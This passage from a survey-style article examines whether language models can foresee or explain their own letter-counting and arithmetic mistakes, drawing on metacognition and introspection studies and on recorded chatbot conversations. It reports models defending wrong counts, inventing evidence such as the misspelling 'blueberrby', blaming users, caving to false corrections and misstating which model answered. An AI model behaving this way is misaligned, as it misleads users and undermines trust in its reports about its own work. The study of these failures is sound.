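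Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science and medicine, and on 100,000 arithmetic calculations. The models had to answer without writing out any working. Across all subjects, their stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. These models did worse than those Barkan and colleagues tested, perhaps because they were smaller.

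The researchers then trained the models to predict their accuracy, and read the prediction from the models' internal numbers with a probe instead of asking for it in words. The correlation rose to 0.73, though some of the gain may come from the change in method. To find out what the models had learned, they compared the predictions with two properties of the answers. One was accuracy, which they defined as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether right or wrong:

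consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is about 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01.

On medical questions about topics not covered in the training, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5 9B, correlated more closely with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was often confident about questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On calculations, its predictions correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency. But the test calculations were much closer to the training data than the medical questions were. Yax and colleagues found in general that models learned to predict accuracy only for questions close to their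 training data.

The famous letter-counting error was consistent. A model that says "two" nearly every time it is asked how many r's are in "strawberry" has high consistency and low accuracy. If its confidence followed consistency, it would be most confident on this kind of question. It might be better at foreseeing errors that vary from one attempt to the next, as some carry errors in arithmetic seem to.

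The results on calculations don't show that the models knew anything about their tokens either. A model can learn from thousands of examples that it usually gets four-digit multiplications wrong, without learning why. After the training, the models could also no longer answer the questions. They could only predict how accurately the original models would answer, which they did well. A different model trained on the same examples might have predicted this equally well, in which case the skill would have little to do with self-knowledge.

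Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested 12 models on 38 tasks, including mathematics and one letter task, unscrambling words. They grouped unscrambling with questions that tend to elicit made-up answers, so the group's results are weak evidence about letter tasks. In the main experiment, the models first answered and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability ratings generally predicted failure better than confidence ratings did.

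A rating given after an answer isn't foresight, and it may only reflect the answer's length. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that ratings of effort and ability made before starting were a more reliable guide to which questions to trust a model with. So asking a model how much effort counting some letters would take might be more useful than asking whether it will get the count right.

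Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to estimate its chance of solving problems from mathematics competitions, and used the estimate to decide how it should approach each problem. If the estimate was 70% or more, the model made one direct attempt. If the estimate was lower, or the model gave no usable estimate, it went through rounds of checking and correcting its work.

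| Method | Problems solved | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Always one direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Choice based on the model's estimate | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Always self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |

The estimates were good, with a discrimination of 0.859, but using them saved only about 5% of the tokens compared with self-correction every time, and solved slightly fewer problems. Predicting errors may save similarly little in letter counting, because spelling out a word takes very few tokens and a model that always did so would not need to foresee which words it would get wrong.

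The model also didn't choose the careful route, because Yang and colleagues set the threshold and applied it from outside the model. Their problems include arithmetic but no letter tasks, and failures on competition problems usually have causes other than arithmetic errors.

### Choosing between words and code

Programs count letters and multiply numbers reliably. When a model can run code, its choice between code and words therefore indicates whether it acts as if it expected to make mistakes in words. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied this choice on 14 tasks. One task was to find how often a letter occurs in a word and in which positions, and another was to multiply two whole numbers.

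They gave the model either the question alone or the question with an instruction to answer in words or with code. They also tested OpenAI's models with Code Interpreter, a built-in tool that lets a model run programs and see the results. Finally, they had each model rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was of solving the task with code and, separately, in words, and then choose a method.

These are the results for the letter task. The figures in brackets show how often the model used code when it had a choice.

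| Model | Question only | Told to use words | Told to use code | With Code Interpreter | After rating its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 71% | 100% | 89% (90%) | 93% (79%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 78% | 100% | 87% (100%) | 51% (0%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 44% | 100% | 70% (91%) | 5% (0%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 9% | 100% | not available | 34% (26%) |

And these are the results for multiplication.

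| Model | Question only | Told to use words | Told to use code | With Code Interpreter | After rating its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 38% | 100% | 84% (77%) | 91% (81%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 26% | 100% | 100% (100%) | 42% (33%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 15% | 100% | 100% (100%) | 24% (15%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 32% | 100% | not available | 87% (82%) |

When the models received only the question, none of them wrote code for either task. That isn't a fair test of foresight, because nothing told them that anyone would run the code. But they could have worked through the word letter by letter. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on letters rose from 7% to 78% when the researchers told it to use words. A sample of that prompt in the paper also asks for step-by-step analysis, which probably caused the improvement. The model could therefore use a method that would have prevented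 most of its errors, but without the prompt it either didn't use the method or didn't use it well.

With Code Interpreter, the models used code for most letter questions, so they acted as if they expected trouble. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in words and used code for very large ones. It made its errors on numbers in between, which it tried to multiply in words. It seems to have recognized that long multiplication is risky but to have set the threshold for using code too high. The two smaller models used code for every multiplication and made no errors.

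Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are overconfident in their ability to reason in words. That would agree with the studies of predicted success, but a model's choice of method isn't direct evidence of its confidence. OpenAI trained these models to use its tool, and if that training taught the smaller ones to use code for nearly every calculation, they would behave cautiously without estimating their chance of success.

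The confidence ratings are a better test of whether a model's stated foresight matches its actions, and for GPT-4o mini the two clearly differed. With Code Interpreter, it used code for every letter question. When it first had to rate its confidence in answering with words and with code, it never used code and got about half of the questions wrong. This may be partly because the prompt told models to begin in words if the two ratings were close, so a model that rated both methods nine out of ten would have counted in words. But a model that could predict how often it would get letter questions wrong without code should have rated the two methods very differently.

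Claude 3 Sonnet's choices are even harder to explain by self-knowledge, because it used code more often for the task it did better without code. After rating its confidence, it used code for 82% of the multiplications but only 26% of the letter questions. When it had to use words, it got 32% of the multiplications right but only 9% of the letter questions. Training text has many examples of people using a calculator to multiply large numbers and few of people writing a program to count the letters in a word, so the model may have been following human habits. Those habits reflect the fact that people find spelling easy and long multiplication hard, so they are a poor guide to what is hard for a language model.

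These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the problem had already shrunk by the end of 2024. Chen and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, only on tasks where it still did poorly, which did not include letter tasks or multiplication. But later models still made some errors because of the method they chose. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code sometimes added very long numbers without running any.

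Using code doesn't guarantee a correct answer. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o mini used a program for every letter question and still got 13% of them wrong, although it made no errors when the prompt told it to use code. Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes write programs that only print an answer they have already worked out in words. Running such a program can't improve the answer, so counting how often models use code somewhat overstates how well they avoid errors.

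### Telling Claude to number the letters

Developers can also anticipate a model's errors and address them in the system prompt, the text they place before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic publishes many of the system prompts for its Claude apps. The one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, covered requests to count words, letters or characters. It instructed the model to think step by step, assign a number to each item, and answer only after it had finished counting.

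Anthropic probably wouldn't have written this instruction if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reliably behaved this way without it. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which often suggest that somebody once did something foolish. On that reading, the instruction is evidence that the model, or an earlier one, used to answer counting questions too quickly, though it doesn't show how often.

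Anthropic's instruction to Claude never mentioned tokens, and it covered counting words as well as letters. A model doesn't need to know how words are spelled to count them, but it can still lose count, as the lists of apples showed. Numbering each item helps with both words and letters. Claude could therefore follow the instruction perfectly, and avoid many of these errors, without knowing what caused them.

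The May 2025 prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 no longer contained the instruction, most likely because Anthropic had trained the new models to count step by step or because they had become good enough not to need a reminder. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any version of Claude still receives such an instruction. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

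If training did replace the instruction, Claude's behaviour is hard to interpret. A model that numbers the letters in "strawberry" may do so because it expects to miscount otherwise, or because training rewarded it for numbering letters whenever a question contains the words "how many". A test could distinguish these explanations by using unfamiliar tasks that carry the same risk of miscounting but don't look like counting questions, such as writing a sentence with exactly nine "e"s. A model that expected to lose count would check its letters on these tasks too, while a model with only a trained habit might not.

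The source of a conversation also matters. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet carefully numbered the letters of a word in the Claude app in the spring of 2025, it was following instructions in its system prompt. These system prompts don't apply to Anthropic's programming interface, so a developer using it could have seen what the model did unprompted.

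## Recorded conversations in which models explain a miscount

The studies of foresight mostly looked at what models do before they answer. When a chatbot miscounts letters in an ordinary conversation, users often argue with it and post the exchange. These posts show what models write after someone points out a mistake. The table sorts some well-known examples by how the model explained its answer.

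| Response | Example | System and date |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization, correctly applied | no example | |
| Tokenization, with invented details | no example | |
| A human excuse | It "must have missed one" r in "strawberry" | Gemini, September 2024 |
| Blame on the user | The user had "cleverly split up the word" | ChatGPT, August 2024 |
| Defence of the wrong answer | There are r's in positions 3, 8 and 9, which makes two | ChatGPT, September 2024 |
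| Invented evidence | "blueberrby", to show that "blueberry" has three b's | GPT-5 Chat, August 2025 |

None of the models in these conversations attributed the miscount to tokenization, but this doesn't show that models seldom do. The users mostly argued about the number and did not ask for a cause. Conversations in which a model sensibly explained its tokens would also have been less entertaining to share.

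The discussion of tokens came from people rather than the models. *Language Log*, a blog by linguists, has followed the miscounts since 2024. In the comments on its December 2024 post, *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, one reader called tokenization the root cause. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the post, was still puzzled, because ChatGPT could by then count the letters in single words but made many mistakes when it went through a sentence word by word.

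Some of the invented details also came from people. A TechCrunch article quoted by the blogger minimaxir (2025) describes "strawberry" as the tokens "straw" and "berry", but GPT-4o doesn't receive it that way. In *ChatGPT GPT-5.2 miscounts ‘r’s in strawberry*, Çıtak (2025) writes that rival chatbots, even those that run on OpenAI's models, count correctly because they split words differently. But a company can't simply give an OpenAI model another tokenizer, because the model was trained with only one vocabulary. In an online discussion of "egregious", one person said the word was a single token and another said it was three. Both were right, because the number depends on whether a space comes before the word.

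Some models repeated that language models miscount letters but still made mistakes about letter counts themselves. A reader of Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) asked ChatGPT to comment on the post. It agreed that advanced models make basic errors and gave "strawberry" as an example, but said that the correct count was one. In the comments on Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (September 2024), Microsoft's Copilot correctly counted three r's and predicted that ChatGPT would say two, as ChatGPT often did then. When the user asked whether the two systems agreed, Copilot replied that both would say two.

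### Excuses and blame

Gemini told a user that "strawberry" has two r's. When the user replied that he counted three, Gemini agreed, wrote that it must have missed one and thanked him for catching the mistake. A person who says this has usually looked through the word and overlooked a letter. Nothing in the conversation indicates that Gemini had checked the letters, and it changed its answer only after the user gave the right one.

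A model's admission that it miscounted is weak evidence that it has found its mistake, because models also accept wrong corrections. A Language Log reader suggested more and more r's in a word, one at a time, and GPT-3.5 accepted every number up to seven, the highest tried. In 2024 Gemini correctly told a user that "egregious" has two e's. When the user asked if it was sure, it apologized, changed the answer to three and placed the extra e between the i and the o.

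A model's explanation for a miscount can be accurate even when it sounds like a human excuse. minimaxir asked several models how many b's are in "blueberry" and published some of their written reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b guessed that the answer was one, restated the guess as a fact and decided that it could probably just answer, without ever spelling the word. If it had later said that it answered too hastily, that would have fairly described what it wrote, but not explained why it guessed one.

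Language Log quotes an *Inc.* article in which Kit Eaton spelled out "strawberry" for ChatGPT in pieces, counting the r's along the way. ChatGPT replied that Eaton had "cleverly split up the word", which only made it seem as if there were three r's. It later argued that the r in "straw" is part of the word but doesn't change the count.

No model in these conversations said outright that the user had misspelled a word. The closest case involves "riedenheit", which is part of the German word *Zufriedenheit* ("contentment"). ChatGPT's tokenizer treats it as a single token when no space comes before it. In 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to spell "riedenheit", in quotation marks, and added that it meant peace. ChatGPT spelled *Zufriedenheit* instead, as if the user had made a typo. When the user left out the quotation marks, the tokenizer produced three tokens (" r", "ieden" and "heit"), and ChatGPT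 spelled the string correctly.

One attempt at each version is weak evidence, and ChatGPT also answered the single-token version correctly when someone worded the question differently. But the substitution would make sense if the token appeared almost only inside *Zufriedenheit* in the training data, leading the model to treat it as the whole word. Gemini, which receives "riedenheit" as three tokens, handled it correctly. If ChatGPT had replied that the user should check the spelling, it would have attributed to the user an error that its tokens probably caused.

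### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Some tokens don't even correspond to a familiar word. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that when people told GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", with a space in front, it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string has its own token, number 23282. Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, calls such cases glitch tokens.

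The token may come from the username of davidjl123, a Reddit user who wrote more than 163,000 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. If the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer included those posts, the name appeared often enough to become a single token. GPT-4 would have had little opportunity to learn what the token stood for if few of the posts were in the text later used to train it, and the token's embedding would have stayed close to its random starting values.

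Tokenization is a very good explanation for this failure. GPT-4's wrong versions mostly keep the j, d and l, so it seems to have learned a little about the spelling. In Willison's examples, it gives no explanation for the errors and no sign that it had trouble reading the string. This kind of failure might be hard for a model to detect, since it has no second copy of the text to compare with.

Çıtak describes how GPT-5.2, a newer model, responded to another string of this kind, "solidgoldmagikarp", which used to make GPT-3 produce insults and gibberish. GPT-5.2 produced neither, but it described the string as a secret Pokémon joke that developers had hidden on GitHub. The story is false, though one might guess something like it from the name, since Magikarp is a Pokémon.

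### Answers that contradict the spelling

Models often defended a count even when the conversation contained evidence against it. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* quotes a conversation from August 2024 in which ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them up to three, and then insisted that the combined word had only two. Tokenization may hide letters from the model, but that can't explain the last step, because ChatGPT had already given the right total. It had said "two" twice earlier in the conversation, which may have biased it towards a consistent answer.

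In September 2024, Language Log quoted more examples from the comments on a YouTube video. One user got ChatGPT to name its top alternative to two as the number of r's in "strawberry". It chose three, but gave that only about a 5% chance of being right, saying that the word "objectively and grammatically" has two. ChatGPT told another user that the r's are in positions 3, 8 and 9 and therefore total two, but the user had apparently listed the positions first, so ChatGPT may only have copied them. One of the blog's own readers posted a third conversation, in which ChatGPT correctly named the eight different letters in the word. It then counted two r's and one of each other letter, which adds up to nine letters in a ten-letter word.

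Some readers suspected that ChatGPT had learned to answer "two" from people asking how to spell "strawberry". Someone who asks about the r's in the word is usually unsure how to spell "berry", so "two" is a helpful answer. Liberman then asked ChatGPT how many r's occur in the word's conventional English spelling, and it still answered two. Misunderstanding an ambiguous question therefore doesn't fully explain the error, but ChatGPT could still have learned the answer from such conversations.

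"Blueberry" caused a similar argument when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Healy (2025) posted a long conversation in which the model maintained that the word has three b's. The Guardian quoted an answer in which GPT-5 gave a wrong count and explained why other people get it wrong, calling "blueberry" a word "where the middle almost trips you up", according to a copy that the forum user speak easy (2025) posted.

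In minimaxir's tests, GPT-5 Chat, the version without extended reasoning, sometimes supported a wrong count of the b's in "blueberry" by listing them. One list ended with "blueberrby", a misspelling that does contain three b's. In other answers, GPT-5 Chat began with three but corrected itself after spelling the word out properly, with only two b's.

Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated answer above search results, did something similar in 2026. Samaa TV, citing TechCrunch, reports that the feature counted two d's in "journalism" and, as a check, spelled the word "j-o-u-r-n-a-d-i-s-m", which has only one d. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had to write a paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spelled "CODE". According to Language Log's *AI systems still can't count*, the model used the first letters instead and said they were the second letters.

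Many commenters on Healy's conversation thought tokenization explained the miscount. minimaxir disagreed, because Healy had written "blueberry" in several ways, including some that gave every letter its own token, and GPT-5 had answered three each time. That is a good objection to tokenization as the whole explanation, but the earlier wrong answers were still part of the conversation, so the model could have repeated them however Healy wrote the word.

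### Counting through a sentence

In December 2024, Liberman gave ChatGPT a longer task, counting the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. It went through the sentence word by word, but left some words out and miscounted ten others. Eight counts were too high, such as three for "becomes" and two for "Nature", and two were too low. It then gave a total of 56, although its list added up to 55 and the right answer was 50. When Liberman asked again, it wrote a short program and got 50.

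Tokenization might have caused some of the word counts, but not the error in adding them up. ChatGPT didn't name a cause for either.

xAI's chatbot Grok did worse on the same sentence. Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024) reports that it found 21 e's and only 4 h's, when there are 27 h's. A reader noticed that Liberman's question itself contained four lower-case h's, so Grok may have counted the letters in the wrong sentence. When Liberman asked more explicitly, Grok answered 17.

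Grok also miscounted whole words, getting the number of "the"s wrong and counting too many "of"s. Common short words like these are normally single tokens, so Grok didn't need to know the letters inside a token to count them. People can lose track in a long sentence too, and one reader who counted the h's by hand got 16.

### Do models count the tokens that contain an r?

Çıtak gives a more specific version of the tokenization explanation, and Dataconomy (2025) gives much the same one. They say ChatGPT answers "two" because two of the tokens st, raw and berry contain an r. This explanation is attractive because it predicts exactly the famous wrong answer, and its other predictions can be compared with other conversations.

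| Question | Tokens containing the letter | True count | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in strawberry, without quotation marks (ChatGPT, December 2024) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| r in "strawberry", with quotation marks (ChatGPT, December 2024) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| e in "becomes" (ChatGPT, December 2024) | at most 2 | 2 | 3 |
| b in "blueberry" (GPT-5 Chat, August 2025) | at most 2 | 2 | often 3 |
| p in "Google" (AI Overview, 2026) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

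The first two rows come from a Language Log reader who asked ChatGPT two versions of the question. The quotation marks split the word into three tokens, so counting the tokens that contain an r would give one without the marks and two with them. ChatGPT answered two and three, so neither answer fits the explanation. The wording of the questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the quotation marks had.

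The token-counting explanation fits the other rows even less well. Counting the tokens that contain a letter, instead of the letters themselves, can make a count too low when one token contains the letter twice, but never too high. "Becomes" can't be divided into three tokens that each contain an e. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* describes an even simpler case, since "Google" contains no p.

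Fu and colleagues' comparison of repeated letters is also evidence against the idea that models count tokens. If they did, they would be right about a letter that occurs twice when the occurrences are in different tokens, and wrong when both are in the same token. The error rates were similar in the two cases.

*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* reports that extra training on the number of r's in several thousand words cut GPT-4o's error rate on other words from 15.25% to 0.74%, with the same tokenizer. The paper suggests that the model learned how many r's each token contains. The training also cut errors on the letter m from 11.77% to 1.60% but hardly changed those on a, so the model apparently did not learn a fully general method. Still, a model can evidently learn that "berry" has two r's even when its input does not separate them, and tokenization does not force it to count only one.

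In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) doubts the tokenization explanation, arguing that "strawberry" is too common for its tokens to be unfamiliar. Familiar tokens aren't necessarily easy to spell, but measurements of letter information inside models support the doubt for common words. The version of the explanation that involves tokens containing an r may persist mainly because people test it on "strawberry", the one word that suggested it.

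### "Seventeen" in ChatGPT's voice mode

In September 2026, a comic video maker who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered three, spelled the word aloud correctly and said that those were three e's. Husk objected repeatedly. At one point ChatGPT said "Alright", but when he asked if it now agreed, it replied that the answer was still three.

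Text tokens might explain the first answer if the system transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model. But the model, GPT-Live-1, takes in and produces speech at the same time, and OpenAI does not seem to have published how it represents speech. It may work partly on short pieces of sound, in which case "seventeen" might not reach it as text tokens.

Text tokens are a poor explanation for the rest of the argument, regardless of how the model processes sound. By then it had spoken the letters one by one, so it had access to the spelling. Either it failed to count those letters or it kept to its first answer despite them, and the video doesn't show which.

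Treating a double letter as one would explain a count of two r's in "strawberry", but not every miscount. A reader of Language Log made a similar suggestion in 2024. It would give three e's for "seventeen", but *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the model answered two when Husk asked in July, just after OpenAI released GPT-Live-1. It also wouldn't explain the extra b in "blueberry".

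In the September video, ChatGPT also said that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode used the older GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to more powerful models but hadn't done so here. ChatGPT was wrong about which model was answering, a much simpler fact about itself than the cause of a miscount.

### Selection and hidden switching

A single genuine conversation shows that a kind of response occurs, but not how common it is, because people choose what to post. Sandlin (2026), in *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, recommends Husk's videos because they get funnier as ChatGPT gets worse. A video in which it correctly counted four e's would have had little appeal. Some conversations may also be fake, and Liberman added "if not faked" when he quoted the ones from September 2024.

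Recorded conversations make miscounts look more common than they are in repeated tests. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* reports that GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of words, so it was right about most of them during the period when its mistakes became famous. When Healy posted his argument about "blueberry", one of his students asked the same question and got the right answer.

minimaxir asked ten models about "strawberry" 100 times each, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash made any mistakes. On "blueberry", most of the models were always right, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. That contrast is hard to explain by a general inability to see letters, since all the models receive tokens and GPT-5 Chat had no trouble with "strawberry". minimaxir suspects that developers trained their models on the older question. The test recorded only counts, though, and nobody seems to have done the same for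 explanations, asking many models hundreds of times why they got a count wrong.

Users also can't always tell which model they are talking to. When GPT-5 came out, a hidden router sent some questions to a reasoning model and others to a weaker one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been broken at first. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick's warning that ChatGPT might switch models within a single conversation. The router can't fully explain the errors with "blueberry", because minimaxir got similar ones by calling GPT-5 Chat directly.

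Such switching is a more serious problem for explanations. If a weak model miscounts and the user asks why, a stronger model may write the reply. The stronger model would have the text of the conversation but none of the internal states that produced the error, so its explanation could not be introspection, even if it were accurate.

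## Studies of where self-explanations come from

A model's explanation that it miscounted the letters in a word because of tokenization may repeat a sentence it learned, or it may reflect how it processed the word. Conversations with the model can't show which, but researchers have found ways to distinguish the two for other kinds of self-report. They compare what a model says about itself with what another model says about it, or they change something inside the model and check whether its report changes too.

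### How the explanation spread

On 20 February 2024, Andrej Karpathy published a video about building a tokenizer. According to the text version, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, it includes a list of questions, such as why language models can't spell words, can't reverse a string and are bad at simple arithmetic, with "Tokenization" as the answer to each. The last question is about the root of suffering, so Karpathy did not mean the list entirely seriously. The surrounding text is more careful, describing trouble with spelling as typically due to tokenization and saying that trouble with arithmetic can be traced to it.

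The list spread without those qualifications. *LLM Tokenization*, a page in a popular guide to prompting, reproduces it as text. Willison (2024) recommended the video the day it came out and mentioned its explanation of why models struggle to reverse strings and do arithmetic. Two years later, Barolo was still using the "strawberry" miscount to introduce tokens to researchers. Karpathy's list appeared slightly before that miscount became famous, so the explanation was already available when people began to ask for one.

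A model can recite a text it has never seen intact. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on many damaged copies of a post by Karpathy about tokenization, roughly 1,000 characters long. In the most extreme case, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones. After this training, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the post word for word.

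In another experiment, the researchers removed every exact copy of some passages a model had memorized from its training data, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages, apparently because near-copies remained. Deleting Karpathy's list from the training data would therefore reveal little about where the tokenization explanation comes from unless all paraphrases of the list were deleted too.

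### What would count as introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes several conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must also affect the report internally, not only through the model reading its own earlier output. Lindsey also requires the model to register the state in some way before describing it, but his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

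"Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" gives an example of an accurate but ungrounded report: a model calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. "I process text as tokens" is the same kind of statement. A model that writes "blueberrby" and then notices the extra b would fail a different condition, that the model not learn about its state by reading its own output, since anyone who read the conversation could notice the extra b too.

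### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known evidence that models have some access to themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time.

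If models could learn about themselves only from examples of their behaviour, GPT-4o should have done about as well. Also, after further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorized facts about its old behaviour.

The ability was narrow. For some features, including the length of the answer, the models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. This happened mainly when the answers were long. The models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The training also did not clearly improve their results on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves.

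Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves by working out internally what they would answer and then reporting a feature of that answer. This would explain the failures with long answers, which a model can't work out in one step. Self-simulation could help a model predict that it will say "strawberry" has two r's, but it wouldn't give the model the reason for that answer.

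### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested grounding by changing Claude's internal state. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded Claude's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its hidden states, and asked whether it noticed anything.

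With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injected patterns did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it towards agreement. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

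Even the successful reports contained details that nobody could check. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Claude correctly connected it with loudness or shouting but also called it "overly intense", which may have been an embellishment. A model can therefore name a real internal state correctly without the rest of its explanation being reliable. For example, it could correctly detect that a word was split into several tokens but make up which tokens they were.

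In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if Claude had written it. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's hidden states from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The text was identical in both cases, so Claude's explanation must have depended on its earlier internal states. A model would need this kind of access to explain a miscount it had already made, though here it led Claude to claim an intention that Lindsey had planted.

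Claude did much worse when the prompt did not tell it what to look for. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, but only two of its answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. A user who asks why a model miscounted gives it no more guidance than this prompt did.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, in open models, the same ability depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Before that training, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to notice an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In Olmo 3.1, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

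The finished Gemma model detected 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, this rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers think models learn during training to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit hides some of what they can detect. If so, a model that says it has no access to how it received a word might also be repeating a learned denial. However, the experiments included no questions about tokens.

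### Training models on the results of experiments

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a model to find out what affected its answers, then trained a copy of the model to predict the results.

In one task, the model received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" at the end, and the copy had to say whether the model's answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, the copy had to predict what would happen to an answer if the researchers replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a different sentence. The table shows how often the predictions about Alibaba's Qwen3 8B were completely right.

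| What the model had to predict | Qwen3 8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of replacing an internal state | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Qwen3 was clearly better than Llama at explaining Qwen3, even though both had trained on the same results. In the hint case, this might again be self-simulation, because the trained copy retains most of the original's knowledge and can therefore predict how it would have answered without the hint.

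The advantage may also come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. In describing what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, Llama 3.1 itself scored 76.2, and Qwen3 scored 70.3. Training also changes the copy that gives the explanations, so it is not exactly the model it explains.

Without this training, Qwen3 predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. Its predictions about itself were unreliable, like Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

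Researchers could apply the same method to tokenization by entering thousands of words, once in the standard split and once as single letters, recording which errors go away with single letters, and training a model to predict those errors from the question. The model might learn to correctly explain its miscounts. But it might learn only that errors on random strings usually come from tokenization and errors on common words usually don't, which another model could learn just as well.

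### Self-descriptions that fit any model

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on whether models can monitor their own thinking and finds it still unclear whether models do this or only imitate it. Several of the studies with negative results used stricter comparisons.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and on predicting words. Language is a convenient subject because a model's knowledge of it can be measured without asking the model questions. Giving "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here" is in effect a preference for the grammatical sentence. The researchers then asked each model which sentence was better and compared its answer with its own probabilities.

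*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tested whether a model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. The second model was needed because most models know the same grammar, so agreement between a model's answers and its own probabilities proves little. The paper found no evidence that the answers matched the model's own probabilities better. The models it tested had no special training in predicting themselves, unlike those in *Looking Inward*, so both results could be right.

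Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about their behaviour more broadly. They used nine existing tests of behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disagrees. For each test, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model ranked the situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that its predictions were useless.

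| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
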